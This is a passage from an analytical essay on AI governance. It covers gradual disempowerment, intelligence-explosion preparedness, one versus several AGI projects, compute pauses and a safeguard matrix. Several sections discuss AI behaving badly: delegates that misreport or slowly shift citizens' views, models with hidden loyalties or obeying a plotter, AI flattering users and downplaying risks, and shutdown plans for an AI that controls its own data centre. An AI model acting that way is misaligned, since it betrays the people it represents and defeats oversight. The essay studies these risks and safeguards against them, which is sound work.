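Resource-rich countries have a mixed record. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds that they grew more slowly on average over four decades, but that some, such as Norway and Botswana, succeeded where others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, did not. Even dictatorships with similar resource income have differed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971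 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

One explanation for Oman's public services is that its rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and provided the services to win support. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that threat.

Norway used its state institutions to bring oil wealth under political control, through heavy government involvement in production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large income (Listhaug 2005, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*). A study of the state oil company Statoil from PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford, describes a messy history but concludes that Norway's system of governance was strong enough to curb the company at a few key moments. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when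 it found oil, so its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a large inflow of easy money if a country builds them beforehand.

However, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Neither would be true of a state that got most of its revenue from AI, so Norway's success is only partly reassuring.

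The comparison also assumes that being needed protects people, which has often been false. A commenter on *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* points to slavery, indentured labour and the violence that Ford's managers used against unions well into the twentieth century. Slave owners needed slaves' labour but could force them to provide it. Economic need seems to protect people only when they can refuse to work, so they can lose influence by losing the right to refuse as well as by losing their jobs.

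### Why a payment can become a weakness

When the state shares out AI's wealth, people come to depend more on the state just as it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The government would then have economic leverage over its citizens, whereas historically they had leverage over it.

Suppose citizens pay $4 trillion a year in taxes and receive $3 trillion in payments and services. A government that drove them out of the economy would lose $1 trillion a year. After automation, they pay $0.5 trillion and receive $6.5 trillion, so driving them out would save the government $6 trillion a year. It may keep paying, out of decency or because voters insist, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

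People who depend on such payments also have less to fall back on. If their savings are confiscated and they have no job prospects, they may have nothing left, whereas a worker can still earn money.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring it first. Economic indicators could include AI's share of output and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Cultural indicators could include the share of the most popular content that people still create. Political indicators could include how complex laws have become and how large a role AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has started to collect such figures.

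There is still no widely accepted measure, according to Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report. They suggest looking at which groups can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can impose an outcome when they agree, and minimal if it needs every one of its members to do so. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats:

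| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement changes only one seat, but after the third, the AI members can make decisions on their own and the people no longer can. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. On this committee, a rule that any group with enough votes to decide must include a person would allow at most two AI members.

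An indicator of human influence can stay high while that influence declines. If a committee of five votes on three options that an AI picked from a hundred, every coalition still consists of humans, but the AI has already made most of the choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence. An auditor could detect it by showing an independent panel a random sample of the 97 rejected options. If the panel often prefers one of them to the committee's choice, the AI is steering the outcome.

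### Reserving decisions for people and slowing adoption

A law can require that a person, rather than an AI, make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or ending someone's benefits. This keeps an official in place who can refuse an unjust order and answer citizens' questions. But officials may gradually stop checking what the AI recommends. As with approvals of new AI models, the fact that officials rarely refuse doesn't show whether this has happened, but an inspector can find out by planting recommendations that are clearly wrong. If officials caught 90 out of 100 planted errors last year and catch 30 this year, human control has weakened, even if the law hasn't changed.

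The skills needed to take back control can also disappear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people. For example, a benefits agency could work without AI for one week a year. If clearing the backlog takes two weeks at first but four months a few years later, the agency is losing its ability to return decisions to people.

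Slowing AI adoption across the whole government would preserve more of the state's need for people. As long as the state relied on human tax inspectors, judges and soldiers, their refusal to cooperate would matter. But departments could keep their staff while contractors' AI did the real work. Warning signs would include rising spending on outside AI services, few new trainees and officials who can't explain their own decisions.

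Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps. As AI becomes more useful, organisations gain more by evading the limits, and a country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. A government that adopts AI slowly may also struggle to regulate companies that adopt it quickly.

### AI that represents individual citizens

A country could give every citizen an AI delegate instead of keeping AI out of politics. The delegate would read proposed laws, explain how they would affect the citizen and argue for the citizen's interests faster than any human representative could. This would help most in negotiations too fast or complicated for people to follow.

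Delegates that share a bias could change the result of a vote. Suppose 52% of citizens support a proposal. If every delegate has a 5% chance of misreporting its citizen's view, reported support is 51.8% and the proposal still passes. If only supporters' delegates make these errors, perhaps because one company built all the delegates, reported support falls to 49.4% and the proposal fails. An outside body could check for this bias by interviewing a random sample of citizens and comparing their answers with their delegates' reports.

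This check would miss a delegate that slowly changed what its owner wanted. To catch this, interviewers could also question people who had discussed the issue without their delegates, and look for a growing gap between the two groups' answers.

Even a perfectly loyal AI delegate may be too weak to protect a citizen's interests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people's future position to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak for them, but humans make all the important decisions, and many care more about their own growth and security. If a government kept the strongest models for itself, citizens' delegates could argue honestly and still lose nearly every dispute with it. Measuring how often delegates win these disputes would reveal the problem better than surveying how much people like them.

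### A constitutional right to a share

A constitution could entitle every citizen to a share of the income from AI. A government would then need more than an ordinary majority to cancel the payments, and citizens could sue if the payments stopped.

The right to a payment could lose its value even if nobody repealed it. A fixed $12,000 a year would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years if prices rose by 3% a year. A share of AI companies' profits could shrink if the companies recorded more of their income as costs. Even a payment that kept up with prices could leave people with less influence. If the payment doubles after inflation while the economy grows tenfold, citizens are better off, but their share of the economy falls by four-fifths.

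Official reports should therefore show what the payment buys, especially housing, food and energy, and what share of national income it represents. It also matters whether the government still loses court cases over the payment and obeys the rulings. If citizens can't enforce their right to the payment, it depends on the government's goodwill, as Alaska's oil dividend did in the year the governor cut it.

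### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Forethought's Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he argues that people will still own capital when wages disappear, and that AI can invest it for them. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that problems that develop slowly leave time to respond.

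Kulveit replied that government AI would probably be aligned with the institution, not with the people nominally in charge of it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, made a similar point about figurehead monarchs in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Critics answer that it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution for English kings to lose their power. Kulveit also objects that wealth doesn't protect people's judgement, because culture shapes what they want to do with their wealth.

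The main disagreement is over whether keeping humans in charge would weaken a group once or repeatedly. In a thought experiment, two rival groups both have obedient AI. Group A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while group B adds that its human members must stay in charge. If this condition reduces B's strength relative to A by 5% every year, B will have only 60% of A's strength after ten years, whereas a single 5% loss would leave it at 95%. Davidson's side expects something like the single loss, because an AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide what to do with the proceeds. Defenders of the thesis expect people to face the choice between safety and speed repeatedly.

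Davidson also describes a version of the thesis that he finds more convincing than he expected. In a crowded market, people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Truthful AI would still be available, but most people wouldn't choose it.

Elections and property rights might also survive when governments no longer need their citizens' labour. Politicians compete for the votes of retired people, who no longer work. But their states still need younger workers, so this example can't show what would happen if states needed no workers at all.

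### What research can test so far

The thesis is hard to test because many signs fit both a good and a bad outcome. If AI drafts most laws, voters may be losing control or getting better laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for including too little detail about the social mechanisms that would produce the result.

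*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real use of AI models. It studies particular situations, such as a person whose work with AI no longer expresses their own values, and distinguishes these from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected if teams of people and AI produced work that reflected human values less well but still outcompeted people working alone. Finding disempowerment in individual conversations wouldn't show that governments were becoming less responsive to citizens.

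A more direct test would compare governments that adopt AI at different speeds. If the intelligence curse thesis is right, governments that come to rely less on citizens' taxes and labour should become less likely to change policy when public opinion changes, even where elections remain free. If they stay just as responsive after several elections, the case for the thesis would be weaker. But by the time the results were clear, citizens in the fastest-adopting countries might already have lost the power to act on them.

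## Preparing for change too fast to foresee

A government that wants to protect its citizens could still fail if new problems arrive faster than officials can deal with them. Advanced AI might help people invent so much, so quickly, that laws, hospitals and armies can't keep up, even without a rogue AI or a power-hungry owner. Planning for this is especially hard if the inventions lie beyond Vinge's prediction horizon.

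### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would have had to make these decisions without being able to think any faster.

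Their estimate of how this could happen uses the same kind of equation as Ord's model of AI software, but applies it to technology as a whole:

growth rate of technology = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is now the level of technology and L is total research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on earlier economic studies. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

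To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because the pace of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, and 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, because ideas become harder to find ten times as fast. Over the decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

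People can't supply that much extra research, but AI might. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and there is no software explosion. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AI doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

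The weakest step is the assumption that more thinking can replace laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But they also consider a model in which many experiments have to happen one after another, so extra researchers soon have little to do. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. However, the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that including it makes the case unclear. They still think that pace is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow AI down.

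Progress would also be uneven. It would be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower where trials take time, as in drug development.

### The case against a sudden leap

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a sudden leap. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that an invention changes society only after somebody turns it into a product and people reorganise their work around it. They expect this to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

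AI has spread slowly by some measures too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because learning on real roads could kill someone. Gaining new scientific knowledge may require experiments on people or organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

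They say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. It is convincing for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but less so for weapons, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval and may only have to succeed once. Slow adoption could even make an attack worse, since the hospitals and water companies that need new defences are among the slowest to install them.

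### Four strategies, from the most foresight to the least

**Giving up dangerous technologies.** Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, Joy called for public discussion and raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up research in these fields, which is known as relinquishment. Relinquishment requires the most foresight, because people have to recognise dangerous knowledge before anyone has it.

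*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's proposal unrealistic. Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy in a 1998 conversation, agreed that the dangers were real but argued that giving up whole fields would sacrifice cures, drive the work underground and require something like a totalitarian state to enforce. He accepted narrower bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

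Narrow relinquishment has some support among scientists. In December 2024, 38 of them warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and might escape the immune system. Their warning came before anyone could make such bacteria, but only because this danger was foreseeable.

**Developing protection first.** In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The approach doesn't require anyone to give up a technology forever, but funders need to know which inventions are dangerous, which would protect people, and how long each will take. Many inventions are both dangerous and protective. For example, a tool that predicts how a virus will change could help vaccine designers or an attacker.

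**Favouring defence and decentralisation.** Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to prefer those that don't put a central authority in charge. Examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and open tools for checking information. Supporters of d/acc don't need to predict each attack, but they need to know whether a technology favours defenders. Sometimes no good defence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build than to defend against.

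Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong and recover from it. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Resilience needs the least foresight, but someone still has to decide how much to hold in reserve.

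### Ten biological threats in one year

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rapid progress could make engineered diseases easier to create, and that without substantial defences a single release could kill most people on Earth. They recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens. The table shows how each of the four strategies might deal with one such threat, and with ten in the same year:

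| Strategy | Preparation | Main cost | Likely failure with ten threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Ban the most dangerous research and screen orders for synthetic DNA | Lost medical research | The bans miss threats that nobody foresaw |
| Protection first | Fund vaccines, treatments and tests early | Spending on threats that may never appear | Trials and factories can't handle ten at once |
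| Defence and decentralisation | Clean the air in buildings and make tests locally | Equipment for millions of buildings | Air filters don't stop a disease that spreads through food or water |
| Resilience | Keep spare hospital beds, equipment and food | Capacity that sits idle in most years | The first outbreaks use up the reserves |

Bans are less likely to all hold as the number of threats grows. If each of ten bans has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%.

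The plan to develop protection first can fail because AI doesn't speed everything up equally. Suppose a vaccine takes a year to design and another year to test and manufacture, while the threat it guards against takes three years to develop. The vaccine is ready a year early. But if AI makes designing the vaccine and developing the threat ten times faster, and testing and manufacturing only twice as fast, the vaccine takes 7.2 months and the threat takes 3.6, so the threat arrives first.

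Official schedules add to the delay. The US drug regulator has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and it held the one on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology progressed ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much progress as five months do now.

Cleaner air works against many airborne diseases at once, including unknown ones, but on its own it may not stop any of them. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. In the tenth round of infection, one original case leads to about 58 new cases instead of about 59,000. The disease is still spreading, but doctors have far more time to find a treatment.

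Stockpiles also give people more time to respond, but they run out. If a hospital has enough extra equipment for 90 days and each outbreak lasts 60, it can cope with one outbreak and half of the next. To get through the rest, it would need a supplier that could restock it during the emergency, when every other hospital wanted the same equipment.

### The emergency plans that GovAI wants

In a GovAI paper that also covers monitoring and speed limits, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare society for an intelligence explosion that happens anyway. They recommend emergency plans for a major AI-driven cyberattack or biological incident, disruption of the labour market, geopolitical instability, and loss of control over highly capable AI.

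A useful plan would settle questions that take too long to argue about during a crisis. For a cyberattack, for example, it could name the official who is allowed to disconnect a power company from the internet and say how the company would keep running without its usual software. For a loss of control, it could say who has the authority to order a data centre to shut down, and how staff would do it if the AI had access to the normal controls. Rehearsals would show whether the people named in the plan could do these things.

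A labour shock also calls for preparation. If an employment agency can process 50,000 new benefit claims a week and a million people lose their jobs at once, the last of them will wait 20 weeks. A law passed beforehand could require the agency to pay a basic amount immediately and check claims later. Some payments would be mistaken, but people could pay their rent in the meantime.

GovAI also wants citizens, civil society and the branches of government to be able to detect, document and contest unlawful or harmful uses of AI. Someone who loses a benefit because of an AI's decision needs to know that an AI made it, and needs a record of the reasons and an official or court with the power to reverse it. If an agency's AI makes 10,000 such decisions a day and a court can hear 20 appeals, judges need the power to suspend all similar decisions until they have examined a sample. A legislature needs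 its own experts and AI tools, or it will have to rely on the agency's account of what went wrong.

### What governments have done so far

Several governments have acted on parts of this list. California's frontier AI act created a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The planned warning channel between the United States and China could help in an international crisis.

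On biological threats, Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A US executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise the American screening rules and paused some federally funded research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

No government appears to have published an emergency plan for an intelligence explosion as a whole. Officials will learn through reporting channels that something has happened, but these channels don't give anyone the staff, money or legal power to respond.

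### Planning for what nobody can describe

A plan for unforeseeable events may be too general to help much or too specific to fit what happens. Britain had detailed plans for a pandemic before Covid-19, but they concentrated on influenza, and in 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A general plan to "stay flexible and work together" would have avoided that mistake, but it wouldn't have supplied any masks.

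Some safeguards respond to a symptom, whatever its cause, so nobody has to understand the cause before they take effect. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which briefly pause trading when prices move too far. This approach works only if regulators know what to measure and can safely stop the process, which they can't do with an epidemic, for example.

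MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some decisions are worth making early whatever happens. International rules can last a long time, so early choices matter. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries may soon negotiate new rules that would later determine who can use the solar system's resources. Other preparations, such as training officials or setting up an institution, take years. When the paper appeared in 2025, civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain still couldn't easily use the strongest AI models available to the public.

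Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning control of all future resources, and its rival offers it a guaranteed 20% of them instead. Most governments would prefer the guarantee. But once one country has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to share.

Governments could also agree in advance on a trigger for convening an emergency committee, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. The committee could then meet automatically, even if its members still disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Until the trigger was reached, governments would need to do little beyond measuring AI's share of the work.

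MacAskill and Moorhouse would concentrate on problems that will arrive before AI can help solve them, and on opportunities that will disappear by then. They think other work can wait, and see limited value, for example, in expanding the search for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it much faster.

The value of these preparations depends partly on how likely people are to keep control of AI. Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 60% chance of taking over will expect them to matter in at most 40% of cases, compared with 99% for someone who puts the chance at 1%. The higher risk is a good reason to spend more on alignment, but the other preparations are still about 40% as valuable as they would be at the lower risk.

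Early decisions can also turn out badly, and a bad treaty may last as long as a good one, so it is safer to settle procedures than detailed outcomes. For example, a law could let a government close laboratories or data centres in an emergency, but end that power after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it. The drafters could write such a law without knowing what the emergency would be, but they would need to make sure that the legislature could still meet and could get reliable information from someone other than the officials using the power.

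## Choosing safeguards that do not undermine one another

An emergency law that lets officials shut down data centres could stop a dangerous AI, but a ruler could also use it to switch off his opponents' AI. Many safeguards that make one kind of singularity less likely can make another worse, so governments have to judge them together.

### One AI project or several

Some plans would merge all leading AI work in the United States, or in a group of allied countries, into a single project, mainly for security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that frontier research at private American labs is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. It could also pause without a domestic rival overtaking it.

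Hadshar and Davidson question these advantages in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. China might merge its own projects in response and speed up. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause, but politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it hard to stop. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

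The danger of concentrated power is clearer. Because the project would have no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A charter could limit the project only as long as the project obeyed it.

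Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. Their view depends partly on their estimate that the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is below 10%. Someone who put the risk at 50% might accept more concentrated power to get a reliable pause. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, although he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

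Some compromises combine central control with competition. A central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with companies that compete to adapt and sell them. The project would still have the newest model before anyone else, which would matter most during a software explosion. Alternatively, several companies could compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

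### Pausing research while chips pile up

Pausing software research while chip production continues could make a later intelligence explosion faster. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China hold back software progress from about 2030 while the supply of computing power keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra computing power would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

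Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts a government would do this, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Factories and robots could quickly rebuild the lost computing power, so both countries might have to destroy much of their industry too.

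Davidson would instead start by stopping the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips later, but they would struggle to get rid of chips that people had come to depend on.

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the plan defends its growth in compute. Inspectors can count and guard chips, but a better algorithm can leak to a secret project. Developers with plenty of compute can also use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. The co-author accepts that the extra chips could make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown, and cites a colleague's estimate that an international deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that a version of the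 plan that limits compute would be easier to enforce.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how growing compute weakens an agreement to pause. In his example, compute doubles every six months. A country six months behind a leader that has paused needs 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less from the leader as the gap closes. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to respond to cheating. Inspections good enough to deter cheating become too expensive after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends that to 32 months, still well short of the five-year halt in Plan A. The scenario is invented, but it shows why a pause may need better inspections each year.

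But more chips don't always make a pause worse. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers an 18-month rise from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. A 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The model in use during the pause is not very dangerous, and the extra chips later let developers spend less time with dangerous models. But if the pause begins after about month 13, the model in use is already so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than it prevents.

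The result assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If laws and safety checks can't keep up, the danger could rise much more steeply, and Davidson's worry would apply even to an early pause.

### What happens if a policy blocks only one explosion

As Forethought argues, a software explosion would tend to concentrate power, while a full-stack explosion would tend to spread it. If a government only banned new chip factories, it would therefore block a full-stack explosion but leave a software explosion possible. The ban would also protect the advantage of whoever already owned the most chips. A government that limited hardware would also need to limit automated research, or at least impose strong checks on the companies doing it.

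Blocking only a software explosion would give more countries a say, but Forethought thinks it might give authoritarian countries an advantage, because they could expand industry faster. The chips they built could also speed up a software explosion if the block later failed.

### Warning the public without teaching rivals

Anthropic redacted METR's study to avoid helping others go faster, but the redactions made the study harder for outsiders to check, as "Detecting self-accelerating AI research in time" explains. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different information. Rivals who read that a company has doubled its pace mainly learn that doubling is possible, but if they also read how the company did it, they might be able to copy the method within weeks.

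The AI Futures Project recommends going much further under Plan A and publishing nearly all training code and algorithms. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that outsiders could then properly criticise safety cases, though it accepts that algorithms would probably leak to secret projects. The Plan A co-author gives these rough estimates for three levels of openness:

| What outsiders learn | Progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
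|---|---|---|
| Nearly all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Redacted reports from isolated auditors | 24% | 40% |
| An occasional yes-or-no signal from isolated auditors | 7% | 0% |

If these guesses are right, moving from redacted reports to full openness more than doubles what the public learns and increases the leak by about half. That looks like a good trade under the agreement the estimates assume, in which inspectors watch most of the world's chips. Today, however, a rival could immediately use a published method on its own large clusters.

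Full openness could also make companies less eager to race, since competitors would copy any breakthrough. Safety research would lose its commercial value for the same reason, so the co-author suggests large public subsidies for it. For now, a company could publish its growth rate and the share of its research done by AI, and show its methods only to a regulator.

### How widely to share powerful AI

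Sharing strong AI with courts and rival companies helps them check those in power, but it can also help attackers and add competitors to the AI race. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues against a single project but concedes that decentralised development may make safety standards harder to maintain. A comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* concedes the opposite, that some spread of AI might be good because it reduces concentrated power.

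The benefits may level off before the risks do. Suppose each organisation with a copy of a model has a 2% chance a year of losing it to thieves and a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in it, independently of the others:

| Organisations with a copy | Chance that someone finds the loyalty | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 66% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 87% |

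Here, ten organisations provide most of the protection that 100 would, at a fraction of the risk. This result depends on the organisations being independent. If a president chose ten loyal agencies, they might miss problems or fail to report the ones they found.

Sharing models with rivals also shortens the leader's head start. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, rivals would be at most about a year behind. This would make it harder for a plotter to get far ahead, but it would also give a responsible leader less time to pause before rivals caught up.

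### What 25 AI researchers thought of the remedies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

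The researchers were split over red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. One researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Vague limits are hard to enforce, but a precise one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the actual danger.

Some thought a safeguard could do more harm than it prevents. Enforcing a ban on self-improvement might require authoritarian control or intrusive surveillance, which would make it easier for a government to abuse its power. Limits set too early could also block useful research and look foolish later.

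According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on automated research. However, the paper describes only five as clearly preferring transparency to fixed limits (red lines), a preference they often volunteered. People can support both, so the near-agreement on transparency is weaker evidence against red lines than it first appears.

The abstract also says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their strongest coding and research systems for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others gave mixed answers. The most common reasons for secrecy were protecting a competitive advantage and saving scarce chips for research. Ten interviewees mentioned the pressure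 to earn money from customers, which favors release.

The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to help classify the answers. The study's arguments are therefore more useful than its percentages. The interviews also predate METR's measurements at Anthropic.

### Which safeguards help against which singularity

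In the matrix below, "helps" means that a measure makes a kind of singularity less likely or less harmful. The rows follow the order of the sections that explain the measures, from "Detecting self-accelerating AI research in time" to "Preparing for change too fast to foresee", and the last row is the single project. The entries are rough judgements, with a reason wherever the effect is disputable. The second column covers both AI-technology and full-stack explosions.

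| Safeguard | Software explosion | Chip and factory explosions | Economic singularity | Seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing evidence of acceleration | Helps, unless rivals learn the methods | No effect | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Speed limit on AI research | Helps, but unused chips may pile up | Harms if investment moves into chips | Helps | Helps, unless one developer cheats in secret | Helps | Helps |
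| Alignment and containment | Helps | Helps | Harms if firms trust AI with more jobs | Harms if AI obeys a plotter | Helps if advice is honest, harms if people delegate too much | Helps |
| Cap on new chips | Helps a little, since old chips still work | Helps | Helps | Harms, since current owners keep their lead | Helps | Helps |
| Treaty with inspections | Helps while inspectors can catch cheats | Helps | Helps | Harms if a ruler abuses the monitoring | No effect | Helps |
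| Shared access to strong models | Harms, since more groups can race | No effect | Helps small firms, but speeds up automation | Helps, despite more chances of theft | Helps citizens challenge decisions | Harms if attackers gain new tools |
| Law-following AI and loyalty audits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps until rulers change the law | No effect |
| Basic income from a public fund | No effect | No effect | Helps | Harms if a ruler can stop payments | Harms if people lose other leverage | No effect |
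| Decisions reserved for people | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps if people really decide | Harms if decisions come too slowly |
| Emergency plans and reserves | No effect | No effect | Helps | Harms if emergency powers don't expire | No effect | Helps |
| Single national project | Helps if it can pause, harms if rivals speed up | No effect | Harms if it charges monopoly prices | Harms, since fewer outsiders can expose a plot | Harms if the public gets worse AI | Helps if it prevents theft |

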